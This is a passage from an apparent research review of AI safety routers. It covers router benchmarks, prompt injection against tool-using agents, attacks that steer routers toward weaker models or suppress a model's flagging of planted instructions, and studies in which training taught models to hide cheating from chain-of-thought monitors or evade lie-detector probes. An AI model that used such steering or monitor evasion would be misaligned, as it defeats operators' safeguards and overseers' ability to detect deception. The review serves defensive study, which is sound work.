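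√(ln *k* / 2*n*).

With roughly 79 requests in a test group, this limit is 6.6 points for two models and 15.5 points for 44. The part due to picking the wrong model is at most √(ln *k* / 2*m*) + 2Δ, where *m* is the number of training requests and Δ is the largest change in any model's harm rate between training and test. Collecting more requests shrinks everything except Δ, so an operator who expects new kinds of attack can't rely on a bigger test set of old attacks to find the safest model.

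It is debatable which condition is closer to a real service. Bhatti and Vaddina argue that a safety router exists for requests unlike those it was tuned on, so the test with new categories is the relevant one. But removing a whole category is a severe test. Many new attacks reword a known request, and operators retrain. Anthropic, for example, trained a classifier against the June bypass of Fable 5 within weeks. Results on AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, suggest that mild novelty matters little. Hindsight was worth 0.3 points with a random split, 0.4 when the users' tasks were new, and 2.8 when whole sets of tasks were new.

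The HELM figures also depend heavily on one category, copyright, which accounts for 100 of the 393 requests. Without it, the extra value of hindsight on new categories falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. The router's lead in the full pool also depends on the judge. Its 3.1-point lead over the model chosen on training data shrinks to 1.0 under one judge and disappears under the other. In pools of two, its lead stays between 0.6 and 0.9 points whichever judge the researchers use.

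They measured the value of hindsight on seven sets of safety results to see how general it is. Of the seven, these four left the most room for a difference.

| Test results | Models | Value of hindsight, familiar groups | Value of hindsight, new groups | Share of a perfect router's gain, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 44 | 0.26 points | 4.54 points | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.36 points | 0.76 points | 40% |
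| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 points | 0.53 points | 12% |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.06 points | 0.19 points | 3% |

The first three passed a statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance, and HarmBench passed only a second test that they added later. On the remaining three sets, some models gave no harmful answers, so hindsight could add little. On two of those sets, its advantage was slightly smaller with new groups than with familiar ones. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted at least 2 points for AIR-Bench and found about half a point. On the four sets in the table, hindsight overstates the fixed model's performance more when the requests are new, but the effect is large only on HELM.

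### A ceiling of about two points for agents

AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as email, and hides malicious instructions in what the tools return. An agent that obeys these instructions causes harm. A router has to choose the model before the agent starts, when its only input is the user's harmless request.

Even a perfect router would gain little here. On the 949 scenarios with the most room for improvement, the fixed model chosen on training data did harm in 2.3% of cases. A router that always picked the safest model for each scenario would have lowered this by 1.8 points, to 0.5%. The real router's predictions were good, with an AUROC of 0.88, but tuning set λ to zero in every test group, and the router always picked the fixed model.

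Defences affected harm far more than the choice of model did. Under one type of attack, GPT-4o caused harm in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 6.8% with the strongest defence. An operator with limited time would do better to add such a defence than to build a router.

Bhatti and Vaddina also tested arrangements that send low-risk requests to a cheap model and the rest to the fixed model chosen on training data. Thirteen of these caused less harm than a mix of fixed models with the same planned budget and still completed at least 70% of tasks. In twelve, the cheap model did no harm even when it handled everything, so deferring some requests to the other model slightly raised the harm rate. In the thirteenth, the cheap model alone did harm in 5.9% of cases, and deferral cut this to 0.3%. This fits the theory of deferral, since deferring reduced harm only where the other model was much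 safer.

The two-point ceiling does not apply to a system that can change models partway through a task, after the hidden instruction has arrived. A monitor that read the agent's work at that point had an AUROC of about 0.70 on new tasks and new attacks. The data contain only complete runs by a single model, so they don't show what would have happened after a switch. A separate experiment in the paper showed that attackers can also influence whether a model recognises a hidden instruction.

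### Hard requests and harmless ones

An average harm rate can hide the requests on which deferral does damage. Bhatti and Vaddina sorted the HELM requests by the share of models that answered them harmfully. Then they examined what happened in pools of three models when a router sent a request to a model other than the fixed one.

| Share of models that answered harmfully | Extra harm when the router deferred |
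|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0.7 points |
| 15% to 30% | 4.2 points |
| 30% to 50% | 17.3 points |
| 50% to 70% | 33.3 points |

When most models fail on a request, the fixed model may be one of the few that handle it well, and switching to another is then almost always worse. Some of the increase is automatic, because a bad choice can't do much damage when nearly every model is safe, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They split the requests at random within each band, so the figures are not comparable with the 0.7-point gain on new categories. The figures are still a reason for an operator to check a router separately on the hardest requests, where a mistake is most likely to produce a harmful answer.

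The fixed model had the lowest harm rate of all 44, but it also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If the median model refused 10 harmless requests in 100, the fixed model would refuse about 16. A ranking by harm rate alone does not count these refusals.

There is still a good reason to route requests, even if routing doesn't reduce harm below the safest model's level. A service could let a more helpful model answer ordinary requests and use the cautious one only for risky ones. This would be worth doing if the harm rate stayed about the same and the service refused fewer honest users. Anthropic's reasoning for Fable 5's fallback is similar.

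### What studies of accuracy found

Much larger tests exist for routers designed to improve accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. They measured accuracy and cost, not harm, and chose the best single model after seeing the results.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
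| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Perfect router | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers beat the best fixed model but captured only 17% of the possible gain with small models and 13% with large ones. Several routers did worse than the best fixed model, which was GPT-5 in the large-model group. When choosing between GPT-5 and a much cheaper model, RouteLLM scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-5 alone. FrugalGPT's cascade scored 6.3 points lower than GPT-5 but cost less than half as much. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was about a quarter less accurate than GPT-5 even though it could choose GPT-5.

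Choosing the best single model in hindsight made no difference in this benchmark. When Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed its published results with all 20 small models, the model that did best on the training data also did best on the test data, even when the test data included whole datasets that were not in the training data. This is probably because one model was clearly ahead. In safety results, the ranking can change from one category to the next, so an operator can't assume that the best model on past data will also be best on new data.

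The best routers came close to the accuracy of using the best model for each dataset, which suggests that they mostly learn to recognise the subject of a question. A small study of fourteen models, *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), supports this. A perfect router would have answered 31 more questions correctly than the best fixed model, and a table listing the best model for each type of task gained 19. The table was built from the same results it was scored on, so it too had the benefit of hindsight.

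Li and colleagues split their questions at random, so the test questions covered familiar subjects. A router that relies on recognising subjects should do worse on new ones. *SeLMRoute* (2026) reports lower accuracy for every version of its router when a whole dataset was missing from training. But the loss can be small. The router in *LLM Router* (2026), which reads models' internal states as they process a question, lost 0.7 points on humanities and social science questions when it was trained only on science and technology questions. GraphRouter, which maps the links between tasks, questions and models, lost 5.7 points. It was the most accurate of the six methods when its training covered all subjects, but fell to fourth when the subjects were new. A ranking of routers on familiar subjects is therefore a poor guide to which one will do well on new ones.

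*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports the clearest benefit over a fairly chosen fixed model. Shihab and colleagues proved that choosing the fixed model with hindsight makes the possible gain from routing look smaller on average, and they chose theirs on separate data. They used eight small models and four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The best router was 1.4 to 2.6 points more accurate than the fixed model, which was 7.5% to 14.4% of what a perfect router could have gained. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so these gains amount to between three and eight questions. After correcting for having compared eleven policies, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

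In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a benefit for safety itself. Their system estimates a request's risk, then refuses it, passes it to a component trained to catch disguised attacks, or intervenes while the model is writing. Attacks succeeded much less often, and the system remained useful on ordinary requests. But it chooses between defences built around a model, whereas a router in Bhatti and Vaddina's sense chooses between separate models. The result is consistent with Bhatti and Vaddina's findings on AgentDojo, where defences also mattered more than the choice of model.

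### What the comparison leaves open

Routing should help most when each model is weak where another is strong, but Bhatti and Vaddina had no good agent data with this pattern. On AgentDojo, one model was so safe that there was almost nothing to gain from using others. When they removed the safest models, a router beat the fixed model by 2.9 points on average, but its task completion rate was 6.5 points lower. They don't count this as evidence for routing, because they used the test results to decide which models to remove. They also tested attacks hidden in the instruction files that agents load, but had only 38 usable scenarios and got no meaningful result.

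The routers were also much simpler than the ones companies use. They had only the text of a single request, mostly in English, without any earlier conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic can also use activation probes, the model's draft and the account's history. Better signals might make a router accurate enough, but the companies would have to test this on kinds of attack absent from their training data.

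The study gives the least evidence about systems that send risky requests to a deliberately weaker model. Its judges marked each answer as harmful or not, and its router was designed to avoid harmful answers. In the misuse formula, these marks measure how often a model complies, but not how much its help adds. A model that scores lower on one can score higher on the other. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. A judge who looked only for compliance could still give both models the same harm rate if both always tried. By that measure, rerouting the requests to Opus 4.8 would achieve nothing. To test such a system fairly, researchers would have to score what the sender can do with each answer, and compare the routed service with each of its models answering every request.

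## How senders, models and operators can game a router

Bhatti and Vaddina compared routers on fixed sets of requests, so no sender was trying to influence the router. In a live service, some senders will try, because the router decides which model they get. Training can also lower a model's risk scores without making the model safer. An operator may save money whenever a flag moves a request to a cheaper model.

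### A second way to attack a service

If a service has only one model, a malicious sender has to get that model to comply. A router gives the sender another target, because changing its decision changes which model answers. If the router saves money by using a cheap model that refuses less, the sender wants the cheap model. If flagged requests go to a less capable model, as with Claude Fable 5, the sender wants to avoid the flag. Amazon researchers reported a bypass of this kind in June 2026.

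In the misuse formula, a malicious sender's expected harm with model *j* is *a*ⱼ × *u*ⱼ, the chance that the model complies times the harm its help adds. A sender with full control of the routing can pick the model with the highest product. In the earlier example, the product was 100 units for the capable model and 30 for the fallback, so this sender would choose the capable model and rerouting would prevent no harm. In the version where the fallback's product was 120, the sender would choose the fallback. Adding a model to the pool can never reduce the harm from such a sender and may increase it.

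Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured partial control of this kind in *RerouteGuard* (2026). They altered 250 harmful prompts to steer four RouteLLM routers towards Mixtral-8x7B, a weak model that gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts, compared with 10.4% for the strong model, GPT-4o. Without steering, each router sent about half of the prompts to each model.

| How the router decides | Harmful answers before | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker has no access |
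|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a quality score for each model | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Looks up similar past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

On the first router, an attacker who could see its scores raised the share of prompts going to Mixtral to 96.2%. With harm rates of 76% for Mixtral and 10.4% for the other model, that share alone predicts an overall rate of 73.5%, almost exactly the measured 73.4%. The attack therefore worked by changing which model answered, not by making either model more likely to give a harmful answer. Success varied widely between routers, and on the fourth, seeing the scores did not help. All four routers are designed to save money and none checks prompts for harm, so the figures don't show how easily someone could steer a router built for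 safety.

An attacker with full control of the routing would have raised harm in only one of Bhatti and Vaddina's thirteen cascades for agent tasks, the one whose cheap model was unsafe by itself. Forcing every task to that model would have undone the benefit of deferral and left the agent completing only 30% of its tasks. An operator can check for this weakness by testing each model on all the malicious requests.

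### When the signal is the model's own warning

Some signals come from the model doing the work. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 1,342 runs in which an agent with no added defence loaded a file containing planted malicious instructions. Harm followed in 0.4% of the runs where the agent's output flagged the instructions and in 63% of the runs where it didn't. A router that left flagged runs alone and moved the rest to another model would look almost perfect on these figures. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because one automated judge decided in a single step both whether the agent had flagged the instructions and whether the attack had succeeded.

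The researchers then let an attacker choose among existing versions of the attack based on half of the repeated runs, and tested the choice on the other half. An attacker who had to use one version against all five models gained nothing. An attacker who knew which model it faced cut GPT-5.4's flag rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. Measuring with a fixed word list instead of the judge's verdicts showed a similar drop. The other four models' rates didn't change, because three of them flagged nothing in either condition and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already at its lowest rate.

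It is less certain that the attack did more damage. Its success rate rose by 15 points when all combinations of test conditions are weighted equally, but by only 2 points when those with more runs get more weight, and the uncertainty range for the 2-point increase includes zero.

Bhatti and Vaddina combined the logged runs to estimate the effect on a routed service. The first model kept a task if it flagged the instructions, and otherwise a fallback model took over. Most of the models rarely or never flagged anything, so 94% to 98% of tasks went to the fallback. The attack that lowered GPT-5.4's flag rate reduced the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, depending on the method. Harm fell because the attacker had switched to the version that worked best on the first model, while one fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was vulnerable only to the standard version. Without Sonnet among the fallbacks,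 the attack raised the estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

Some invented numbers show how the same drop in flags can have opposite effects. They assume that flagged runs do no harm.

| | Attack version A | Attack version B |
|---|---|---|
| First model flags it | 25% | 3% |
| Runs that go to the fallback | 75% | 97% |
| Total harm if the fallback fails on 90% of A and none of B | 67.5% | 0% |
| Total harm if the fallback fails on 40% of A and 60% of B | 30% | 58% |

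An operator who measured only the flag rate would conclude that version B is more dangerous with either fallback. An attacker who also knew the fallback could avoid mistakenly choosing B against the first one. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that such an attacker raised harm by 2.6 to 11.9 points, although the lowest of their four estimates was compatible with no effect. All four assume that the flag appears before the agent does anything harmful, but the logs don't record the timing.

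### Telling users which model answered

Only the attacker who knew which model it faced lowered the flag rate, which is a security reason to keep the model's identity secret. Notifying users of a switch also confirms to an attacker that a particular attempt triggered it. But users have good reasons to want to know which model they are using. When Codex switched developers to GPT-5.2 without notice, they couldn't tell why their results had changed, and errors made by Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have gone undetected.

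It is hard for operators to hide which model answers a request. ChatGPT users found undisclosed switching in the data their browsers received. Hiding that data would not be enough, because *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method, IRIS, that identifies the model behind a service from the text of its answers. Such a method lets customers check for a downgrade, but it also lets attackers find out which model to target. Withholding the model's name therefore delays a determined attacker and leaves most honest users uninformed.

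The conflict is smaller when the attacker is not the user. A person who plants instructions in a file usually doesn't see the notice that appears in someone else's conversation. They could still open their own account and learn which model usually handles that kind of task, especially if the routing is predictable.

A reasonable compromise is to name the model and give a broad reason for the switch, but withhold the risk score and the threshold. Users then know which model answered, and an attacker can't measure how close each attempt came to avoiding the flag. Operators should still test their defences against attackers who know which two models are in use, since the names are hard to hide.

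### Defences for the router

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a filter that checks requests before they reach the router. They trained a small language model to judge whether two requests are of the same kind (both normal or both manipulated). The filter compares each new request with four normal ones and blocks it if at least three comparisons indicate manipulation.

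In tests with equal numbers of normal and manipulated requests, the filter classified at least 99% of requests correctly. It cut the success rate of known attacks from 86–100% to zero and took 0.009 seconds per request. Having the four routers vote barely helped, because the same manipulation usually worked on all of them.

The filter was weaker against attackers who had adapted to it. Those who could see only its scores still failed, but those with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Gemini's misuse probes also had much higher miss rates in adaptive tests than in tests with ordinary requests.

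Zhang and colleagues give the filter's average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The filter would have wrongly blocked about 4% of 11,421 genuinely complex requests. Even at 2.5%, a service with 100 manipulated requests in a million would block about 25,000 legitimate ones, and only 0.4% of the requests it blocked would be manipulated. Sending flagged requests to a default model that refuses reliably would do less damage than blocking them.

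The researchers trained and evaluated the filter on harmless requests manipulated to reach the expensive model. The main gap for safety is that they did not test it on harmful requests steered towards a model that refuses less, so the near-perfect results are evidence only that it protects the operator's budget.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, changed how the router learns instead of adding a filter. They considered services whose models are trained before the router. An attacker may want the router to make any mistake, or to choose a particular recipient. The motive could be money, for example if the attacker has a stake in an outside expert who is paid per case.

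Their method, SARD, adds a penalty to the usual surrogate loss:

training loss = ordinary deferral loss + ν × the largest shift in the router's scores that a small change to the input can cause.

A higher ν makes the router harder to move but can reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-100, the image collection from the earlier deferral experiments, the results were:

| Accuracy of the whole system | Ordinary router | SARD |
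|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that aims for any wrong recipient | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that aims for the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy when nobody attacks. If all errors count equally, its overall accuracy is higher only when attackers alter more than about 10% to 15% of inputs, depending on the attack. Few services face that many attacks, but a smaller share would justify SARD if errors on attacked requests did more damage. In a test of object detection, SARD lost only half a point without an attack, and it broke even when attackers altered between about 1.7% and 2.6% of inputs.

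The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. It covers only changes up to a fixed small size. That limit suits the pixel values of an image, but a sender can rewrite a text request completely. The theory also assumes that the change affects only the router and leaves every recipient's answer the same, whereas in a language service the altered text normally reaches the answering model too. The training examples must come independently from the same stream as later requests. Montreuil and colleagues prove consistency for the worst-case deferral loss, which doesn't guarantee that the router will handle any particular request correctly.

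### When training rewards a low risk score

A model can stop triggering a risk signal without any sender's help. Suppose a developer lowers the reward during training whenever a monitor flags the model. The model can then earn more reward by behaving better, or by behaving just as badly in a way the monitor misses. Both changes earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever it finds first, and the model can learn to evade the monitor without intending to deceive anyone.

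OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this effect for a signal taken from a model's own statements. A second model monitored the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for plans to cheat on programming tasks. When OpenAI penalised these plans, the first model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the resulting code might have caught more.

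Developers have accidentally applied such pressure to the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that OpenAI had, against its own policy, rewarded or penalised the chain of thought in some training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

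Signals that read internal states can also be gamed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used an activation probe as a lie detector to help label training examples. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector caught a random share *t* of lies, the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3*t*, which is less than the reward for truth once *t* exceeds one third. Yet more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive even when the detector caught up to about 70% of lies. The detector's misses were not random, so the model could learn which kinds of lie went undetected.

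Models became honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept them close to an honest starting model. A training method that learned from fixed examples instead of the model's own attempts kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave evaluated the answers with the original model's activations, so their result shows that a model can learn to write text that passes a fixed probe, but not that the trained model's own internal states became unreadable.

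Some evidence suggests that a model's internal states can still reveal the truth when its statements don't. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with rewards that sometimes taught them to bluff about whether a program was correct. On one set of logic tasks, a linear probe that the researchers had fitted before the training could still detect the truth after the model's statements had become dishonest. However, the training had not rewarded a low probe score, and developers may sometimes train models on probe readings. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses such readings as a reward to make models' claims more accurate.

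Training may also restore lost readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) added a training stage that strengthens the link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models with degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of what monitors had lost. In models without that damage, it also helped activation probes predict unsafe behaviour.

The safest course for a routed service is to keep the router's signal out of training. If a developer rewards the model for avoiding fallbacks, the fallback rate may drop while the harm stays the same. Choosing between versions of a model by their fallback rates would create a milder form of the same pressure. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training, so that developers can detect a model that has adapted to the monitor used in training.

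### When a flag saves the operator money

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that large models are expensive to run, so providers have a reason to covertly substitute cheaper ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites measurements of silent downgrades at gateways, which are services that offer several companies' models through one connection. An operator whose router switches models for safety could present the same substitution as a safety measure.

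An operator can save money by lowering the router's risk threshold so that more requests go to a cheaper model. If the requested model costs 5 cents per request and the fallback costs 1 cent, each switch saves 4 cents. Flagging 5% of a million daily requests instead of 1% saves another $1,600 a day, even if every additional flag is a false alarm. The operator can truthfully describe the change as a wider safety margin. Users bear the loss in quality, so the operator has little financial reason to reduce false alarms.

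Operators can also have mixed motives for routing decisions. When OpenAI stopped sending free users to reasoning models in December 2025, it cited the new default's safety scores, but the change also reduced its costs. The safety claim may still be true, but outsiders need more than the stated reason to judge the decision.

An auditor with access to the service's records could look for several differences:

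| Record | Expected if the purpose is safety | Expected if the purpose is saving money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores of switched requests | Above a threshold set in advance | Often low or missing |
| Timing of switches | Follows changes in what people ask | Rises when computing power is scarce |
| Reason for changing the threshold | New evidence about missed harm or false alarms | A change in prices or capacity |
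| Tests of the fallback | Compare both models on flagged requests | Cover only price and speed |
| Charge to the customer | Price of the model that answered | Price of the model requested |

No single row is conclusive. A wave of attacks may coincide with a shortage of computing power, for example, and a careful operator may still have a poor billing system. To check the pattern, the auditor would need a log that records, for each request, the model requested, the model that answered, the risk score, the threshold and classifier version in force, the cost and the load on the service. The operator would have to store the log in a form that the operator couldn't later alter.

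As with ChatGPT's distress router, the most informative test is to compare both models' answers to the same switched requests. If the fallback's answers are no safer, the switch has no direct safety benefit. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend fixing the comparison model in advance and publishing paired results for each request, which would let an auditor recalculate the benefit. For sensitive conversations, the operator could give the auditor confidential access instead.

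Customers without access to the logs can test the service from outside. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test that checks whether a service is using the model it advertises and can also estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute. IRIS calculates how many queries an auditor needs for a given error rate, but it can estimate that share only if the auditor already has reference answers from the substitute.

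These methods identify the model but not the reason for the switch. Auditors can help establish the reason by sending harmless test requests. If an operator reports a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 ordinary harmless requests should trigger a switch. If 30 in 1,000 do, either the reported rate is wrong for that kind of request or something other than risk is causing switches. The test requests must resemble normal traffic, because a dishonest operator could otherwise recognise them and answer them with the advertised model. Auditors also need accounts with realistic histories, because account-level checks like OpenAI's may never affect a new account.

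## How routing can concentrate failures

A router can do harm even when nobody manipulates it, because it affects where a service's failures occur. The models it chooses between may all fail on the same requests, leaving it no safer option. Its errors may fall mostly on one group of users. It may send the riskiest requests to a single fallback model or one queue of human reviewers. In each case, the service's average failure rate can still look low.

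### Models that fail on the same requests

Suppose a service has two models that each fail on 5% of requests. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of requests, so a perfect router could reduce failures to 2,500 per million requests. If both models fail on exactly the same requests, the failure rate stays at 5%, or 50,000 per million, whichever model the router picks.

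Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this overlap in 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no router or vote that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Because there were only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Chen proved that the correlations between pairs of models' errors, which researchers usually report, aren't enough to work out how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on 100 out of 1,000 requests, and every pair shares 20 failures. If these are the same 20 requests for every pair, all three models fail on 2% of requests. If they are different for each pair, at least one model always succeeds. In Chen's data, the estimate based on pairs was that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the problems,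 less than half the measured rate.

Shared failures are harder to detect when the models also give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. When one model checks another's draft, a shared mistake looks like confirmation. They also found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, but models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from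 Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The evidence on harmful answers is more encouraging. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts, just over half of them malicious, to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Of these prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven. A router that always chose a model with a harmless answer, when there was one, would therefore have given harmful answers to only 0.3% of the prompts.

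The overlap was much greater among models from the same family. All three Gemma models gave harmful answers to the same set of at least 61 prompts, including 43 that no model from another family answered harmfully. Each Gemma model gave harmful answers to between 5.1% and 6.2% of prompts. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed together on about one prompt, or about four if only the malicious prompts could lead to harmful answers. Mishra and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared training data and methods.

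OpenAI and Anthropic both choose fallback models from their own ranges, where failures are likely to overlap most. In Anthropic's test of 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave harmful answers to 2.91% of prompts and Opus 4.8 to 2.54%. These separate rates don't show how often both models fail on the same prompt. They would both fail on about 0.07% of prompts if their failures were independent, but on 2.54% if Mythos 5 failed on every prompt that Opus 4.8 did.

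### A cutoff that keeps average error below a target

RACER, the router that may call several models for one question, sets its threshold by *conformal risk control*, a method that keeps average error below a chosen target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* calibration examples whose correct answers the operator knows. Each error has a loss of at most *B*, and the target for the average loss is α. The operator picks the least cautious setting for which

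(total loss on the calibration examples + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

For a misuse detector, a missed harmful request can count as a loss of 1. With 999 known harmful requests and a target miss rate of 1%, the operator can lower the threshold until the detector misses no more than nine. The added *B* allows for the worst case, in which the detector also misses the next harmful request. With fewer than 99 known harmful requests, no threshold meets the target, even if the detector catches them all.

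Attackers can void the guarantee by sending requests unlike the calibration examples. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In a test on medical images, the target was to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing abnormal growths. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it was probably above 10% in nearly half of them. An operator calibrates on only one set and can't tell whether its miss rate is above the target.

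The proof also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any request. The miss rate meets this condition, since flagging more requests can't add misses. But harm from the routed service can still increase, because a flag can send a request to a fallback model that complies more readily. In that case, a cutoff that controls the miss rate doesn't guarantee any limit on harm.

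In Hao and colleagues' RACER, a base router first estimates each model's chance of being right. RACER then adds an imaginary model that stands for declining to answer, with a score of 1 minus the highest real estimate. In one version, RACER selects every model that scores above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.50. If the estimates are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, RACER calls the first two models. If they are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, RACER gives no answer, because only declining, at 0.70, scores above the cutoff.

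Across four tests with seven open models, the best version of RACER averaged 62.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. Most of that gain came from the base router, which scored 60.9% without RACER. RACER added more, 3.6 points, to a weaker base router that had probably sent every question to the same model, since its scores matched one model's on all four tests.

RACER's measured risk can also be low when its models fail together, because declining counts as a success if no model could have answered. If every model fails on 10% of questions and RACER declines all of them, those questions add nothing to its measured risk, even though the users get no answer.

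### Choosing models that cover each other's failures

RACER scores each model separately, so it may call two good models that fail on the same questions. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026), in *CopRoute*, describe a router that takes this overlap into account. Suppose three models have answered 100 questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers among the 20 that A misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 |
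| B | 78 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 15 |

Ranking by accuracy alone puts B second, which leaves 18 questions that both A and B miss. CopRoute puts C second because it correctly answers more of the questions that A misses, leaving only five that both A and C miss. CopRoute then keeps adding the model that correctly answers the most questions that all earlier models missed.

For a new question, CopRoute follows this fixed order and decides how many models to call. Suppose a base router estimates that A has a 0.80 chance of being right and C has a 0.60 chance. Assuming their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.92. If the cutoff is 0.90, CopRoute calls both models and stops. If A's estimate were 0.95, CopRoute would call only A.

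Conformal risk control compensates for the false assumption that the models fail independently by setting the cutoff on a separate group of questions. If the models fail together more often than the estimates imply, their failures on those questions raise the cutoff, and CopRoute calls more models.

Kasa and colleagues tested CopRoute on recorded answers from ten datasets. It needed the fewest calls on nine datasets with a 5% target for the chance that every called model is wrong, and on eight with a 10% target. It made a median of 24% and up to 79% fewer calls than one version of RACER. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning where the router could choose from 100 models, CopRoute called 12.7 models per question at the 10% target and RACER called 44.6. The benefit came from the order in which CopRoute called the models. Ranking them by accuracy instead required up to 27 more calls per question,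 while correcting the stopping rule for measured overlap rarely helped.

A low chance that every model is wrong doesn't guarantee a good final answer, because the system still has to pick one. These are the results on MMLU, the set of exam questions, with eleven models and a 10% target:

| System | Models called | Final answers correct | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopRoute | 2.99 | 80.97% | $1.90 |
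| RACER | 5.64 | 80.18% | $3.55 |
| Every model | 11 | 80.19% | $4.47 |
| Best single model | 1 | 81.39% | $1.43 |

With CopRoute, at least one of the models called gave the right answer about 90% of the time, but the system often chose a wrong answer instead. The best single model was cheaper and more accurate than CopRoute. Choosing the right answer matters even more for safety, because calling more models creates more chances of a harmful draft.

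No ordering of the models can overcome failures that they all share. On one set of programming problems, all eleven models failed the same 13.4%, so neither target was achievable. CopRoute also depends on questions being similar to those used to set its cutoffs. Cutoffs from one dataset led to higher error rates on another until the researchers recalibrated them.

### What a low average allows

Suppose a misuse detector misses 1% of harmful requests overall, and 2% of harmful requests are in one language. The detector could miss half the harmful requests in that language and none of the others, because 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. In general, if the overall miss rate is α, a group that makes up a share *g* of harmful requests can have a miss rate as high as α/*g*. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard method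 cannot detect such a failure.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found this kind of gap in a system that screened for heart disease. The system listed one or more possible answers for each person and referred anyone with more than one to a clinician. The list was meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time. It did so 99% of the time for people aged 18 to 39, but only 82% of the time for those aged 60 and over, who were at the highest risk.

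Setting a separate cutoff for each combination of age and sex brought every group to 90%. But the system then referred 71% of the oldest group to clinicians, up from 59%. Fixing unequal error rates can therefore overload the people who handle the referrals.

Separate cutoffs also need more data. For a 1% target error rate, an operator needs at least 99 known harmful requests from every group. A simulation in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) divided 100 calibration examples among eight subgroups, with a target error rate of 10%. The method became so conservative that the error rate in one rare group was 0.5%. A misuse detector this conservative would produce many more false alarms.

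### When declining or deferring widens a gap

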